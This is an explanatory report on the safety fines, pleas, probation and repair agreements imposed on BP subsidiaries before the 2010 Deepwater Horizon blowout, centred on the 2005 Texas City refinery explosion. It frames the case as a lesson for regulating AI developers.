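# BP's safety penalties before the Deepwater Horizon disaster, and what they show about overseeing AI developers

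## BP, its regulators and the penalties they could impose

BP is a British oil and gas company that has worked in the United States since it found oil at Prudhoe Bay, on Alaska's North Slope, in 1969. On 20 April 2010, a well it was drilling in the Gulf of Mexico had a blowout, an uncontrolled flow of oil and gas, and 11 people died on the Deepwater Horizon rig. By then, US authorities had spent five years penalizing BP over safety. After a refinery explosion at Texas City, Texas, in 2005 and pipeline leaks at Prudhoe Bay in 2006, they fined the company, bound it to agreements requiring repairs, convicted two of its subsidiaries and put both on probation.

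On paper, these penalties look like a system of graduated sanctions, which start mild and grow more severe if violations continue. Fines, repair orders and court supervision are also obvious ways to discipline AI developers, and BP is a well-documented case of a large, rich and technically expert company that faced them.

### A company built by merger

BP had taken its 2005 form only a few years earlier, through a series of mergers and acquisitions. It merged with the American company Amoco in 1998. In 2000 it took over ARCO, another American oil company, in a $34 billion deal, and bought the lubricants maker Burmah Castrol. In 2002 it acquired Veba's German refineries and filling stations. BP's *Financial and Operating Information 2001-2005* (2006) gives this chronology and reports a group profit of $22.6 billion for 2005. That is about $62 million a day, which is useful for judging the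 size of any fine. In a 2012 opinion article, the investigative news outlet ProPublica argued that the mergers added tens of thousands of employees and blurred the chains of command, while the chief executive, John Browne, cut costs, including spending on maintenance and safety.

US authorities mostly dealt with subsidiaries of the London parent, BP p.l.c. BP Products North America Inc. ran the Texas City refinery, which BP had acquired with Amoco. BP Exploration (Alaska) Inc., or BPXA, ran the North Slope operations. BP Exploration & Production Inc. drilled in the Gulf of Mexico. BP America Inc. was the parent of a trading business. Each was a separate legal entity, and a guilty plea bound the company that made it. BP Products and BPXA made the 2007 guilty pleas, so the Gulf subsidiary had not been convicted in either case when its well blew out.

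### What each authority could do

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, inspects workplaces. When its inspectors find a violation, the agency issues a written citation that identifies the violation, sets a deadline for correcting the hazard, and usually comes with a proposed penalty. The maximum penalties in the U.S. Code's *Civil and criminal penalties* (2011) date from 1990. They are $7,000 for a serious violation, one with a substantial probability of death or serious physical harm, and $70,000 for a willful or repeated one. A violation is willful if the employer intentionally disregards the rules or is plainly indifferent to employees' safety. If the employer misses the deadline, OSHA can issue a failure-to-abate notice and propose up to $7,000 more for each day of delay. If the employer contests the citation in good faith, however, days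 of delay don't count until an independent review commission issues a final order. *Federal Civil and Criminal Penalties* (2010), a Congressional Research Service report on the Gulf spill, notes that Congress had also exempted OSHA's maximum penalties from the inflation adjustments that applied to most federal civil penalties. OSHA could therefore reach a large total only by counting many violations or many days.

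A citation also covers only the violations it lists. At the BP-Husky refinery in Toledo, Ohio, BP fixed the violations that OSHA had cited, but inspectors who returned a few years later found the same problems in other units of the plant. OSHA proposed another $3 million in penalties, according to a Department of Labor statement.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act. For an oil spill in 2010, it could impose at most $177,500 by its own administrative order. To seek more, it had to go to court, where a judge could impose up to $37,500 per day of violation or $1,100 per barrel, rising to $4,300 per barrel for gross negligence or willful misconduct. Unlike most of the penalties BP faced, the per-barrel penalty grows with the size of the spill. EPA also has criminal investigators, who build cases for the Justice Department to prosecute.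 Federal agencies, including EPA, can also exclude a company from new government contracts, either temporarily (suspension) or for longer (debarment).

The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA), part of the Transportation Department, oversees pipelines. The U.S. Code's *Civil penalties*, as it stood in 2003, allowed the department to charge an operator up to $100,000 per violation per day, up to a limit of $1 million for a related series of violations. An operator charged the maximum daily rate reaches that limit in ten days, after which further delay adds nothing to the penalty. Congress later doubled both amounts. PHMSA's *Civil Penalty Summary* (2025) gives inflation-adjusted ceilings of $272,926 per violation per day and $2,729,245 for a related series, so an operator charged the maximum still reaches the limit on the tenth day.

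The Justice Department prosecutes companies and sues them for civil penalties, which require no criminal conviction. In criminal cases, a general law on fines gives it more leverage than the safety statutes do. For a willful safety violation that kills a worker, the workplace safety statute sets a fine of $10,000 and a prison term of up to six months on a first conviction. The general law raises the maximum fine for a company to $500,000, or twice the gain or loss from the offense if that is greater, according to the Congressional Research Service. The fine on a single felony count can reach tens of millions of dollars only under the gain-or-loss rule.

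Prosecutors can also negotiate a binding plea agreement, in which the company pleads guilty in return for a fixed sentence that the judge may accept or reject but not change. Or they can offer a deferred prosecution agreement, in which they file a charge but do not pursue it if the company meets set terms, so the company avoids a conviction.

A court sentencing a company can order a fine, restitution to the crime's victims, and probation. During probation, the company must meet conditions set by the court or risk longer probation, new conditions or resentencing. The conditions can extend well into how the company runs its business, and the court can appoint a monitor to check compliance. But a judge who receives a binding plea agreement has little say over these terms, and can only reject the whole agreement if the conditions seem too weak.

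The Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Interior Department, regulated offshore drilling in federal waters. In 1978 Congress gave the department power to fine operators up to $10,000 per violation per day. The program collapsed in 1983 after a lawsuit by Chevron, because the law required the regulator to give an operator reasonable time to correct a problem before fining it. In 1990 Congress removed that grace period for violations that threatened serious or immediate harm and doubled the daily maximum. Inflation adjustments had raised the maximum to $35,000 by March 2007, according to the *Chronological History of the Civil & Criminal Penalties*, a web page by MMS's successor, the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management, Regulation and Enforcement.

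Actual fines were small. ProPublica's *Oil Companies Pay a Pittance in Penalties to Offshore Drilling Regulator*, published shortly after the blowout, found that fines averaged $45,000 over twelve years and that the largest, which Chevron paid in 2001, was $810,000. BP paid a total of less than $580,000 for 12 violations between 1998 and 2007. MMS also had a much stronger power. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *What will MMS do if my operating performance is unacceptable?*, it could revoke a company's designation as operator of one or several facilities, after notice and a chance for review, and the company could then no longer run them.

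### Offenses before the Texas City explosion

BP's first US conviction of the period concerned the illegal disposal of waste at oil wells in Alaska. Between 1993 and 1995 employees of a contractor, Doyon Drilling, injected waste oil, paint thinner and toxic solvents down the outer rims of wells on Endicott Island, an artificial gravel island off the North Slope. BPXA learned of this but did not report it immediately, though federal law required it to. It pleaded guilty to one felony on 23 September 1999. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration \[Alaska\] Pleads Guilty To Hazardous Substance Crime* (1999) breaks down the $22 million cost: a $500,000 criminal fine, the maximum; $6.5 million in civil penalties; and $15 million for a new environmental management system. Prosecutors did not bring additional charges because BPXA had cooperated and had spent about $5 million on improvements during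 the investigation.

The judge passed sentence on 1 February 2000 and added five years of probation. Department of Justice's *BP Exploration \[Alaska\] Sentenced for Environmental Crime* (2000) describes a court-monitored system for all of the group's US facilities that explored for, drilled for or produced oil, explicitly including those in the Gulf of Mexico. So a decade before the blowout, a court had used a plea by the Alaska subsidiary to change how BP managed its Gulf operations. But the order was limited to environmental management and left out refineries, including Texas City. Unless the court extended it, the probation also ended in early 2005, weeks before the Texas City explosion and about a year before BPXA's pipelines leaked.

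In Scotland, BP's refinery and petrochemical complex at Grangemouth had three accidents within two weeks in 2000. A power failure on 29 May forced an emergency shutdown of the refinery. On 7 June a steam main burst beside a public road. On 10 June, as operators restarted the catalytic cracker, a unit that turns petroleum into gasoline, hydrocarbons leaked out, formed a vapor cloud and caught fire. *Major Incident Investigation Report BP Grangemouth Scotland* (2003), by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), records no serious injuries and one minor one, to a member of the public 300 meters from the burst steam main who fell and hurt some ribs. The HSE attributed the lack of worse harm to good fortune. On 18 January 2002 two BP companies pleaded guilty at Falkirk Sheriff Court, which fined BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery Limited £750,000 and BP Chemicals Limited £250,000.

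The HSE reported sustained improvement at Grangemouth by 2003, and BP had sent its largest-ever audit team there well before the court imposed any fine. But BP did not apply the lessons outside Scotland. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, quotes the US Chemical Safety Board's finding that BP did not systematically review its refineries worldwide after Grangemouth, even though the chief executive had told staff in October 2000 that BP would learn from it. The commission thought BP concentrated on the safety of individual workers and neglected process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and major releases. The commission also records a $290,000 fine after a corroded gas line ruptured on a North Sea platform in 2003.

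BP's Gulf subsidiary had its own minor record of penalties from MMS. In July 2004 it paid $190,000 over a fire involving a diverter, the piping that carries gas from a well away from the rig. BP had not installed the system as the approved plan specified, according to *2004 Civil Penalties*, a list now kept by the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), another successor to MMS. A second case, which looks more ominous in hindsight, involved a loss of well control in November 2002, without injuries or pollution. BP had failed to verify that workers were trained for their well-control duties, and the rig lacked a remote station for operating certain diverter valves. Both violations contributed to the loss of control. BSEE's *2007 Civil Penalties* shows that BP paid $41,000 for them on 25 October 2007, almost five years after the incident.

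### The propane agreement and the order of events

On that same day the Justice Department announced that BP would pay about $373 million to settle three unrelated cases. Most of this total, which many later accounts of BP's safety record draw on, had nothing to do with safety. The Department of Justice's *British Petroleum to Pay More Than $370 Million in Environmental Crimes* (2007) lists $50 million for the Texas City explosion and $20 million for the Alaska leaks. The other $303 million or so was for propane trading. In February 2004 traders at a BP America subsidiary had bought more propane than was available in a major pipeline system, then sold some of it at an artificially high price. BP America entered a three-year deferred prosecution agreement that included an independent monitor, and agreed to pay a $100 million criminal penalty, $125 million to the commodities regulator, $25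 million to a consumer fraud fund and about $53 million in restitution.

ProPublica nevertheless included $300 million in Justice Department penalties among the fines it cited to show that BP's safety record was not spotless. The October 2007 announcement included charges against only four people, all propane traders, and none against managers over Texas City or Prudhoe Bay.

The table lists the main penalties in the order BP settled or paid them, with the blowout marked. For the two Gulf fines, the year in the first date column comes from the regulator's case number.

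| Matter | Date proposed | Date imposed or paid | Subsidiary | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaska waste dumping | 23 September 1999 (plea) | 1 February 2000 (sentence) | BP Exploration (Alaska) | $500,000 fine; $6.5 million civil penalty; $15 million management system |
| Grangemouth accidents | February 2001 (report to prosecutor) | 18 January 2002 | BP Oil Grangemouth Refinery; BP Chemicals | £750,000; £250,000 |
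| Gulf diverter fire | 2003 | 6 July 2004 | BP Exploration & Production | $190,000 |
| Texas City explosion, OSHA citations | September 2005 | 22 September 2005 (settlement) | BP Products North America | $21 million |
| Gulf loss of well control | 2004 | 25 October 2007 | BP Exploration & Production | $41,000 |
| Propane trading (not safety) | 25 October 2007 | 16 November 2007 (court entered agreement) | BP America | About $303 million |
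| Prudhoe Bay leaks, criminal case | 25 October 2007 | 29 November 2007 | BP Exploration (Alaska) | $20 million, including restitution |
| Texas City explosion, criminal case | 25 October 2007 | On sentencing, before the blowout | BP Products North America | $50 million |
| **Deepwater Horizon blowout** | | **20 April 2010** | | |
| Texas City, failure to abate | 30 October 2009 | 12 August 2010 (agreement) | BP Products North America | $50.6 million |
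| Prudhoe Bay leaks, civil case | — | 2011 (settlement) | BP Exploration (Alaska) | $25 million |
| Texas City, new willful violations | 30 October 2009 | July 2012 (agreement) | BP Products North America | $30.7 million proposed; $13 million agreed |

BP settled the penalties in the last three rows after the blowout, although the violations came before it. In October 2009 OSHA proposed $87.4 million in penalties at Texas City, then a record. Of this, $56.7 million was for hazards that BP had promised in 2005 to fix but had not. Government lawyers soon found that a clerical error had duplicated 29 violations, and they cut that part to $50.6 million, according to OSHA's *BP History Fact Sheet*. BP agreed to pay the reduced amount almost four months after the blowout. The willful violations were still in litigation then (OSHA, 2010), and OSHA's *BP Texas City Violations and Settlement Agreements*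 dates the $13 million agreement to July 2012. The $25 million civil penalty in the Department of Justice's *BP Exploration Alaska to Pay $25 Million Penalty for Alaskan North Slope Oil Spill* (2011) came five years after the leaks.

The payments in the table total about $187 million, excluding propane, Grangemouth and the cost of the Alaska management system. By the morning of 20 April 2010, BP had settled roughly $98 million of that. It could still argue for a reduction in the remaining $81 million in penalties that OSHA had proposed.

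## How the Texas City fines were calculated

Four penalties over the Texas City refinery make up about $135 million of that $187 million, and none was calculated from the number of deaths and injuries. OSHA calculated three of them by multiplying the number of violations, or days of delay, by a statutory maximum. Prosecutors based the fourth, a $50 million criminal fine, on money BP had saved by leaving a dangerous unit as it was.

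### The explosion of 23 March 2005

Texas City was BP's largest refinery. One of its 29 refining units, the isomerization unit, raised the octane of gasoline components. The unit included the raffinate splitter, a 170-foot tower that separated a hydrocarbon mixture into light and heavy parts. On 23 March 2005, operators were restarting the tower after a month-long maintenance shutdown. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, an independent federal agency that investigates the causes of chemical accidents, published a detailed timeline of the startup in its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

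The day before, a supervisor had told technicians to stop checking the unit's critical alarms because there was no time to finish. At 2:15 a.m. the night shift began pumping liquid into the tower. The level instrument covered only a 5-foot span near the bottom, so it could not show anything above about 9 feet. One high-level alarm sounded at 3:09 a.m., but a second, independent alarm, set slightly higher, never sounded. The operator kept filling past the permitted level, which was common at startups, and stopped when the instrument read 99 percent, or just under 9 feet, although the tower held 13.3 feet of liquid.

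The day shift started pumping again at 9:51 a.m. and lit the furnace that heated the liquid. The procedure required operators to drain liquid from the bottom of the tower as more came in, but one of them had closed the outlet valve, and for about three hours nothing left the tower. Meanwhile the displayed level fell, because once liquid had covered the instrument completely, the reading depended on the liquid's density, which dropped as the furnace warmed it.

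| Time | Level on the display | Actual level |
|---|---|---|
| 11:16 a.m. | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 8 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

Little else could have alerted the crew. The control-room screen that showed how much liquid was leaving the unit did not show how much was coming in. The supervisor left at 10:47 a.m. because of a family emergency, and nobody with technical training took over. The operators were probably tired after working 12-hour shifts for at least 29 days in a row.

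At 1:14 p.m. liquid spilled over the top of the tower into a pipe that ran 148 feet down to three relief valves, which open to release excess pressure before equipment bursts. The weight of the liquid in the pipe raised the pressure at the valves from about 21 to 64 pounds per square inch, above the 40 or so at which they opened. For six minutes they discharged liquid into a drum topped by a blowdown stack, a vent that releases hydrocarbons into the open air instead of burning them in a flare. The drum was too small to hold the liquid, which shot out of the top of the stack, fell to the ground and evaporated into a flammable cloud. At 1:20 p.m. the cloud exploded. The board thought the most likely trigger was a backfire from a diesel pickup idling about 25 feet from the drum.

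The explosion killed 15 people, all contractors in or near temporary office trailers. BP had put trailers there for maintenance work on a neighboring unit and did not warn the people in them that the startup was about to begin. Judge Rosenthal (2009), in *United States v. BP Products North America Inc*, wrote that the trailers were about 150 feet from the stack and that at least 170 people were injured. The board measured 121 feet from the drum to the nearest trailer and counted 180 injured. The authorities ordered 43,000 people nearby to stay indoors.

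### What the Chemical Safety Board found about cost-cutting

The board attributed the disaster to failings at every level of BP, including pressure from executives in London to cut costs. The cuts had begun under Amoco, the refinery's previous owner. An internal BP review in 2002 found that capital spending at Texas City had fallen 84 percent between 1992 and 2000, and maintenance spending had fallen 41 percent during the 1990s. It concluded that the drop in maintenance spending was clearly linked to the refinery's poor condition.

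After the merger, BP's chief executive told business units to reduce their cash costs by at least 25 percent from 1998 levels by 2001. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe after a decade of earlier cuts and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target within a year. Its managers cut training courses, fire drills, inspection staff and safety committee meetings, and reduced the central training department from 28 people to 8. Capital spending on safe operation and legal compliance fell by $33 million, or 45 percent, between 1998 and 1999.

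Executives in London also had warnings. In 2002 they received a study that counted more than 80 hydrocarbon releases at the refinery in two years and raised serious concerns about a major accident. Spending had risen since 2000, but mostly to deal with breakdowns and pay for energy and environmental projects. A few months after the study, the executive in charge of refining told managers that the business was in a financial "crisis mode". BP's target for 2005 was another 25 percent cut.

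The blowdown stack is the clearest link between saving money and the deaths. In 1992 OSHA cited a similar stack at the refinery as unsafe. Amoco argued that the design met industry standards, and OSHA withdrew the citation as part of a settlement. In 1997 Amoco replaced the isomerization unit's drum and stack with similar equipment, although its own standards called for something safer, such as a flare, for major modifications. In 2002 BP's engineers proposed connecting the system to a flare, but BP chose a cheaper option. By 2005 the stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and neither company had investigated any of them.

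The closed valve and the silent alarm are harder to trace to a particular budget decision, though the board thought poor maintenance, understaffing and weak training had all contributed. A flare would have protected people even if the operators had made the same mistakes. Oil & Gas Journal's *BP to pay $21 million in Texas City refinery settlement* (2005) reports that BP's own investigators concluded in May 2005 that a flare or a closed relief system would have made the accident less severe.

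### The 2005 fine

Before the explosion, OSHA had rarely looked for this kind of danger. It chose workplaces to inspect largely by their injury rates, and the rate at Texas City was a third of the industry average. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the agency had done one planned process safety inspection there, in 1998. Over 20 years, during which at least ten workers died at the site, OSHA cited three willful and 82 serious violations and proposed $270,255 in penalties. It collected $77,860, an average of about $900 per violation.

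The $21,361,500 settlement of September 2005 was nearly double the next-largest fine in OSHA's history. OSHA fined BP for each instance of a violation separately instead of grouping similar ones into a single citation, a method it reserves for violations it considers egregious. EHS Today's *BP to Pay $21.4 Million OSHA Fine for Fatal Texas Explosion* (2005) reports 303 willful violations, while the board counted 301. At the maximum of $70,000 each, 303 violations come to $21.21 million, about $150,000 less than the total. OSHA must therefore have charged the maximum, or close to it, for nearly every one.

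Most of the fine was for hazards that had little to do with how the 15 people died. According to EHS Today, 167 of the willful citations and more than half of the fine concerned electrical equipment that was not "intrinsically safe", meaning that it could ignite flammable vapor. The most likely source of ignition, however, was a truck. OSHA also cited BP for failing to assess properly what a blast would do to the trailers. When an agency fines a company for each instance, the penalty grows with the number of defective items, and a refinery has far more electrical fittings than trailer sites. Fining per instance makes sense if the aim is to get every hazard fixed, since the next fire could start at any of them, but it makes the total a poor measure of blame for the explosion.

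The total also depended on where inspectors looked, because BP was not fined in 2005 for violations they did not find. The board criticized OSHA for not following up with a comprehensive inspection of any of the refinery's other units.

BP paid the fine in full but did not admit the violations. The fine equaled about eight hours of the group's profit that year. BP reached a separate settlement over a September 2004 accident that killed two workers at the refinery and seriously injured a third. The fine for that accident was $102,500, according to Oil & Gas Journal.

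### The penalties of October 2009

OSHA returned for a six-month inspection in 2009 to check whether BP had made the repairs it had promised in the 2005 settlement. It issued 270 failure-to-abate notices, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labors OSHA issues record-breaking fines to BP* gives the formula:

270 notices × $7,000 per day × 30 days = $56,700,000

Each notice thus cost $210,000. Removing the 29 duplicates took off 29 × $210,000, or $6.09 million, and left 241 notices and $50.61 million.

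OSHA explained that its area director had charged the maximum daily rate as a deterrent, because BP knew the hazards and the rules so well and could have learned from the site's past accidents. The number of days limited the total more than the daily rate did. BP had until 22 September 2009 to finish the repairs, so OSHA charged only for the weeks after that date, and not for the four years in which workers had been exposed to the hazards.

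The inspectors also found 439 new willful violations, many of which concerned pressure relief systems. At the $70,000 maximum, these came to $30.73 million. BP contested them, and in July 2012 it settled 409 of the 439 for $13,027,000. The U.S. Department of Labor's *BP agrees to pay more than $13 million and abate violations* lists what happened to each group of citations but not how much BP paid for each. If OSHA charged $7,000 for each serious citation and $70,000 for each of the others, the amounts add up to the settlement exactly:

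| Treatment in 2012 | Citations in 2009 | Citations after settlement | Amount each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted as willful | 57 | 57 | $70,000 | $3,990,000 |
| Accepted as serious | 31 | 31 | $7,000 | $217,000 |
| Grouped as repeat violations | 61 | 34 | $70,000 | $2,380,000 |
| Grouped as "unclassified" | 150 | 92 | $70,000 | $6,440,000 |
| Withdrawn | 110 | 0 | — | $0 |
| **Settled** | **409** | **214** | | **$13,027,000** |
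| Still contested | 30 | 22 | | — |

On these figures, BP lowered the total by reducing the number of citations and changing their labels, while the penalty for each willful violation stayed the same. About half of the $15.6 million reduction came from the 110 withdrawn citations. OSHA withdrew them after BP produced documents showing that the equipment was out of service, met good engineering practice or fell outside the rule, and independent experts checked the documents, so that part of the reduction corrected mistakes. Grouping saved BP about $6 million more, without any finding that the violations had not happened.

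EHS Today explained in 2005 that companies fight hard against the word "willful" in citations because it exposes them to prosecution and makes it easier for victims' families to sue. Only 57 of the 409 settled citations kept the word.

### A $28,000 fine for a death

On 14 January 2008, between the two large rounds of penalties, BP employee William Gracia died at Texas City when a 500-pound lid blew off a water-filtration unit during a startup. The unit had defective bolts. Rosenthal reports that BP settled with OSHA for $28,000 and mentions six violations, but OSHA lists four serious citations. Four citations at the $7,000 maximum would total $28,000.

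By comparison, a single failure-to-abate notice in 2009 cost BP $210,000, and the 29 notices that OSHA issued by mistake would have cost it more than 200 times as much as the penalty over Gracia's death. A death does not raise the maximum fine for a citation. If inspectors find only a few violations behind the death and classify them as serious rather than willful, the fine will be small even at the maximum. OSHA seems to have charged close to the maximum in other small cases at the refinery too. Reliable Plant's *OSHA fines BP $92K for violations at Texas City refinery* reports one willful and four serious citations during the monitoring after the explosion, for which the maximum would have been $98,000.

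### How prosecutors reached $50 million

The Justice Department used the Clean Air Act for the criminal case because violating OSHA's process safety rules is not a felony, even if a worker dies. Congress had added a section to the act on preventing accidental chemical releases after the 1984 disaster at a chemical plant in Bhopal, India. According to the department, nobody had prosecuted a company under that section before. BP Products agreed to plead guilty to one felony count and admitted breaking two rules by failing to establish written procedures for keeping the unit's equipment in sound condition and failing to warn contractors about the danger near their trailers.

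To get a fine of more than $500,000, prosecutors had to rely on the twice-the-gain-or-loss rule in the Alternative Fines Act. But a court may not use this rule if doing so "would unduly complicate or prolong the sentencing process". In that case the limit stays at $500,000.

Prosecutors chose to use BP's gain, meaning the money it had saved. After the explosion, BP had replaced eleven other blowdown stacks at the refinery for $50 million and set up an offsite facility for contractors for $33 million. Prosecutors took the share of each cost that they attributed to the isomerization unit, concluded that BP had saved about $25 million by not doing this work there earlier, and doubled that to get $50 million.

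Rosenthal does not break down the $25 million, which looks high, in the prosecution's favor. An average stack cost about $4.5 million, so most of the rest would have to come from the contractor facility, which served a refinery with 29 refining units. Prosecutors also conceded that the law had not required BP to replace the stack or move the contractors, so part of the "gain" was money BP saved by not doing optional work. One prosecutor told the court that "we have stretched the facts as far as we think we can stretch them". BP said that nobody could have proved even the $25 million at trial. The figure stood because both sides stipulated it, meaning they agreed to treat it as established.

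A fine of twice the saving also may not deter a company that expects to pay it less than half the time, because the company still saves money on average by skipping the work unless the other costs of an accident outweigh the gain. BP's other costs were much larger than its criminal fine, which was less than 3 percent of the total. The company paid more than $1.6 billion to settle about 4,000 civil claims and expected to spend another $265 million on work that regulators required.

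### The victims' case for a larger fine

Injured workers and relatives of the dead asked Judge Rosenthal to reject the plea. Prosecutors had negotiated the deal without telling them, and a federal appeals court later held that this violated their right to confer with the government beforehand. The appeals court left the decision on the plea to Rosenthal, who took written statements from 134 people and heard ten speak in court.

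The victims argued that the fine was far too low and proposed several other ways to calculate it. The table shows the main ones and the fine that would result from doubling each amount.

| Basis | Amount | Doubled | Main reason the judge rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery's profits in the 14 months before the explosion | $1 billion | $2 billion | No proof that the profits came from the offense |
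| Savings from not bringing the whole plant into compliance | $450 million | $900 million | The charge covered one unit, and many failings were not crimes |
| $25 million saving × 29 units | $725 million | $1.45 billion | Units had different equipment and different problems |
| Civil settlements | $1.6 billion | $3.2 billion | Included pain and suffering and punitive damages |
| Lawyer's estimate of all victims' financial losses | Over $200 million | Over $400 million | Applied an average from some victims to more than 2,000 people |
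| Losses claimed for 28 victims | $102 million | $204 million | Errors and disputed future losses |

Much of the argument over BP's gain was about how much of the refinery the charge covered. One of the two rules BP admitted breaking, on maintenance procedures, did not mention the isomerization unit, so the victims said it covered the whole refinery. Rosenthal read the charging document as a whole and found that all the specific conduct it described had taken place in that unit.

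The refinery's profits hardly changed after the explosion, even though the isomerization unit never reopened. This also weakened the victims' argument that BP had kept unsafe units running to take advantage of high fuel prices. Prosecutors added that the unit was one of the least profitable in the plant, so a fine based on its profits alone would have been below $50 million.

The victims wanted their losses to include grief, pain and the loss of a spouse's companionship, but Rosenthal held that the statute counts only financial loss, such as medical bills and lost wages. To test whether a court could calculate even that, she then invited the victims' lawyers to submit figures for up to 50 people, including everyone who had died. The lawyers sent figures for 28 people, only four of whom had died.

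The lawyers' figures were unreliable. For one victim, they claimed $3.9 million for a month of medical care, while compensation records showed about $521,000. They based another victim's future losses on a salary of $88,000, twice what his tax return showed. They also claimed $4.6 million in future wages for a man who had returned to work at higher pay a month after the explosion. Rosenthal concluded that resolving such disputes for hundreds or thousands of people would unduly complicate sentencing, so the limit would probably fall to $500,000.

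Prosecutors would have faced other risks at a trial. BP accepted that the explosion would not have happened without its violations, but not that they were the "proximate" cause, a stricter legal test of whether the harm followed closely and foreseeably enough from the crime. It pointed to miscommunication, fatigue and poor supervision, none of which was criminal. The victims replied that a BP manager had testified in a civil trial that the company's felony caused the accident, but Rosenthal was not convinced that this testimony proved proximate cause. Prosecutors might also have had to prove the amount of gain or loss to a jury beyond reasonable doubt. Rosenthal saw good arguments that this was not required, but the question was open.

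The victims were probably right that the explosion had caused more financial losses than the prosecutors' figure of $25 million. BP had already paid $21 million in workers' compensation to 463 injured workers. The victims said this understated their medical costs, because BP had arranged to pay providers about half of their bills. Another $4 million would have brought the total to $25 million, and the 15 people killed had lost all their future earnings. Rosenthal thought a court could not reliably calculate the losses without a hearing that might last longer than the trial, and this reasoning did not depend on the losses being small.

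The doubling rule has a serious flaw as a way to punish industrial accidents. Harm is hardest to put a figure on when an accident has many victims, several causes and lasting injuries. The rule should allow larger fines for these accidents, but they are the ones where the limit is most likely to fall back to $500,000. Prosecutors can avoid this if the company agrees to a number, which gives the company considerable influence over the amount. Rosenthal cites an earlier case in which Union Foundry agreed to a $3.5 million fine after a conveyor belt crushed a worker, with the amount based on what the family might have won in a civil case. David Uhlmann, who led the Justice Department's environmental crimes section from 2000 to 2007, doubted that prosecutors could have won such a fine if the company had fought it.

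A judge who thinks an agreed fine is too low can still reject it. In 1991 a judge in Alaska rejected Exxon's $100 million criminal fine for the Exxon Valdez oil spill because he thought companies would see spills as a cost of business they could absorb. Six months later he accepted a new deal with a $150 million fine. But that deal forgave $125 million of the fine for Exxon's cleanup work and added $100 million in restitution, so the company paid $125 million in all.

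If Rosenthal had rejected BP's plea, the company could have withdrawn it, and prosecutors could not have used its admissions, or the agreed $25 million, against it at trial. The prosecutors might then have won a fine of only $500,000, or lost the case. On 12 March 2009 Rosenthal accepted the plea, which carried a $50 million fine and three years' probation. The fine was the largest criminal fine under the Clean Air Act and apparently the largest for a fatal industrial accident.

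### "No criminal history"

Before sentencing, a federal court normally orders an investigation of the defendant's background. BP Products and the prosecutors asked Rosenthal to skip it, and local rules required them to list the company's criminal history in their request. BP Products stated that it had none, but acknowledged violations at Texas City and criminal offenses by affiliates.

The statement was accurate for BP Products as a legal entity. BPXA had entered the Alaska pleas, and BP America the propane agreement. The victims at first objected that the group's worldwide record included at least nine cases of safety fines, 14 of environmental crimes and five of fraud. They later conceded that the parties had left out nothing about BP Products itself, and stopped asking the judge to consider the conduct of related companies.

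By law, Rosenthal had to consider earlier misconduct by "the organization". She noted that BP Products had a history of poor process safety at Texas City and elsewhere, including a $2.4 million OSHA fine in 2006 for similar violations at its refinery in Ohio. But the court did not count the affiliates' convictions, so it sentenced BP Products as a first offender. Sanctions can grow more severe with each offense only if someone counts the offenses of all the affiliates together.

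Prosecutors did not charge the parent company, BP p.l.c., which had ordered the budget cuts that the Chemical Safety Board criticized. The victims objected to this too, then accepted that the choice was up to the prosecutors. The plea agreement nevertheless barred the federal government from prosecuting BP Products, its parent or its affiliates for any other offenses connected with the explosion that the government already knew about and had evidence of.

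## The Texas City repair agreement and probation

On 22 September 2005, BP Products agreed to pay the $21 million fine and promised OSHA that it would hire an outside expert to examine the refinery and would carry out every feasible recommendation the expert made. Four years later, OSHA concluded that BP had left some of the most important work undone. By then the promise was also a condition of the company's criminal probation, so prosecutors could have asked a judge to punish BP for breaking it, but they gave BP more time.

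### What BP promised in 2005

Most of the cited hazards were easy to remove. In the agreement, OSHA and BP sorted 301 items, the same number as the willful violations the Chemical Safety Board counted, by how BP would correct them. Shutting down the isomerization unit corrected 108, taking its blowdown stack out of service corrected 7, and moving the contractors' trailers and the electrical equipment connected to them corrected 173. BP had done all this by the time it signed, which left 13 items.

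The outside audit mattered more, because it covered the rest of the refinery. BP would nominate a firm with expertise in process safety, and OSHA could reject BP's choice. The firm had to write its first report within six months, then two progress reports, and a final report two years after BP hired it. The audit had to be "comprehensive" and include eleven topics, such as alarms, startup procedures and the location of people near dangerous equipment.

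Most of the later trouble involved two of the topics. One was "the adequacy of pressure relief for individual pieces of equipment", which means checking that each vessel has a relief valve large enough to protect it and set to open at the right pressure. The other was safety instrumented systems, which are sensors and automatic controls that detect dangerous conditions and either return the process to a safe state or shut it down. The isomerization unit had no such system in 2005. A system that measured the tower's liquid level correctly could have stopped the pumps before the tower overflowed.

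Within 30 days of each report, BP had to tell OSHA and the steelworkers' union which recommendations it would carry out, and explain any it rejected. If OSHA disagreed, the two sides would confer, but the agreement gave nobody the power to settle the dispute. OSHA could still issue failure-to-abate notices or ask a federal appeals court to enforce the agreement. BP promised not to oppose an enforcement order, though it could defend itself if OSHA later accused it of disobeying one.

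The agreement did not set a date for finishing the recommended work. It would expire after four years, on 22 September 2009, or sooner if BP certified that everything was complete. OSHA treated the expiry date as the deadline. BP argued that it had no fixed deadline, and Rosenthal agreed that the text did not specify one. EHS Today later suggested that BP might have avoided the failure-to-abate notices, and the record penalty, if the agreement had stated deadlines. That is plausible, but a deadline would not have fixed the other weakness, which was that there was little in-person checking.

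### How AcuTech checked the refinery

BP hired the consulting firm AcuTech, and seven engineers from AcuTech and a second firm, Lloyd's Register Capstone, carried out the audit in May 2006. They identified 26 processes covered by OSHA's process safety rules and reviewed all but the two that BP was closing permanently.

AcuTech tested each of the rules' 14 elements, such as training and equipment upkeep, in at least five units, but it did not test every element in every unit. Michael Sawyer, a safety consultant whom the victims' lawyers had hired, called this a "spot check". By his count, the auditors looked for proper hazard analyses in 31 percent of the units, sound equipment upkeep in 38 percent, and employee training in 54 percent.

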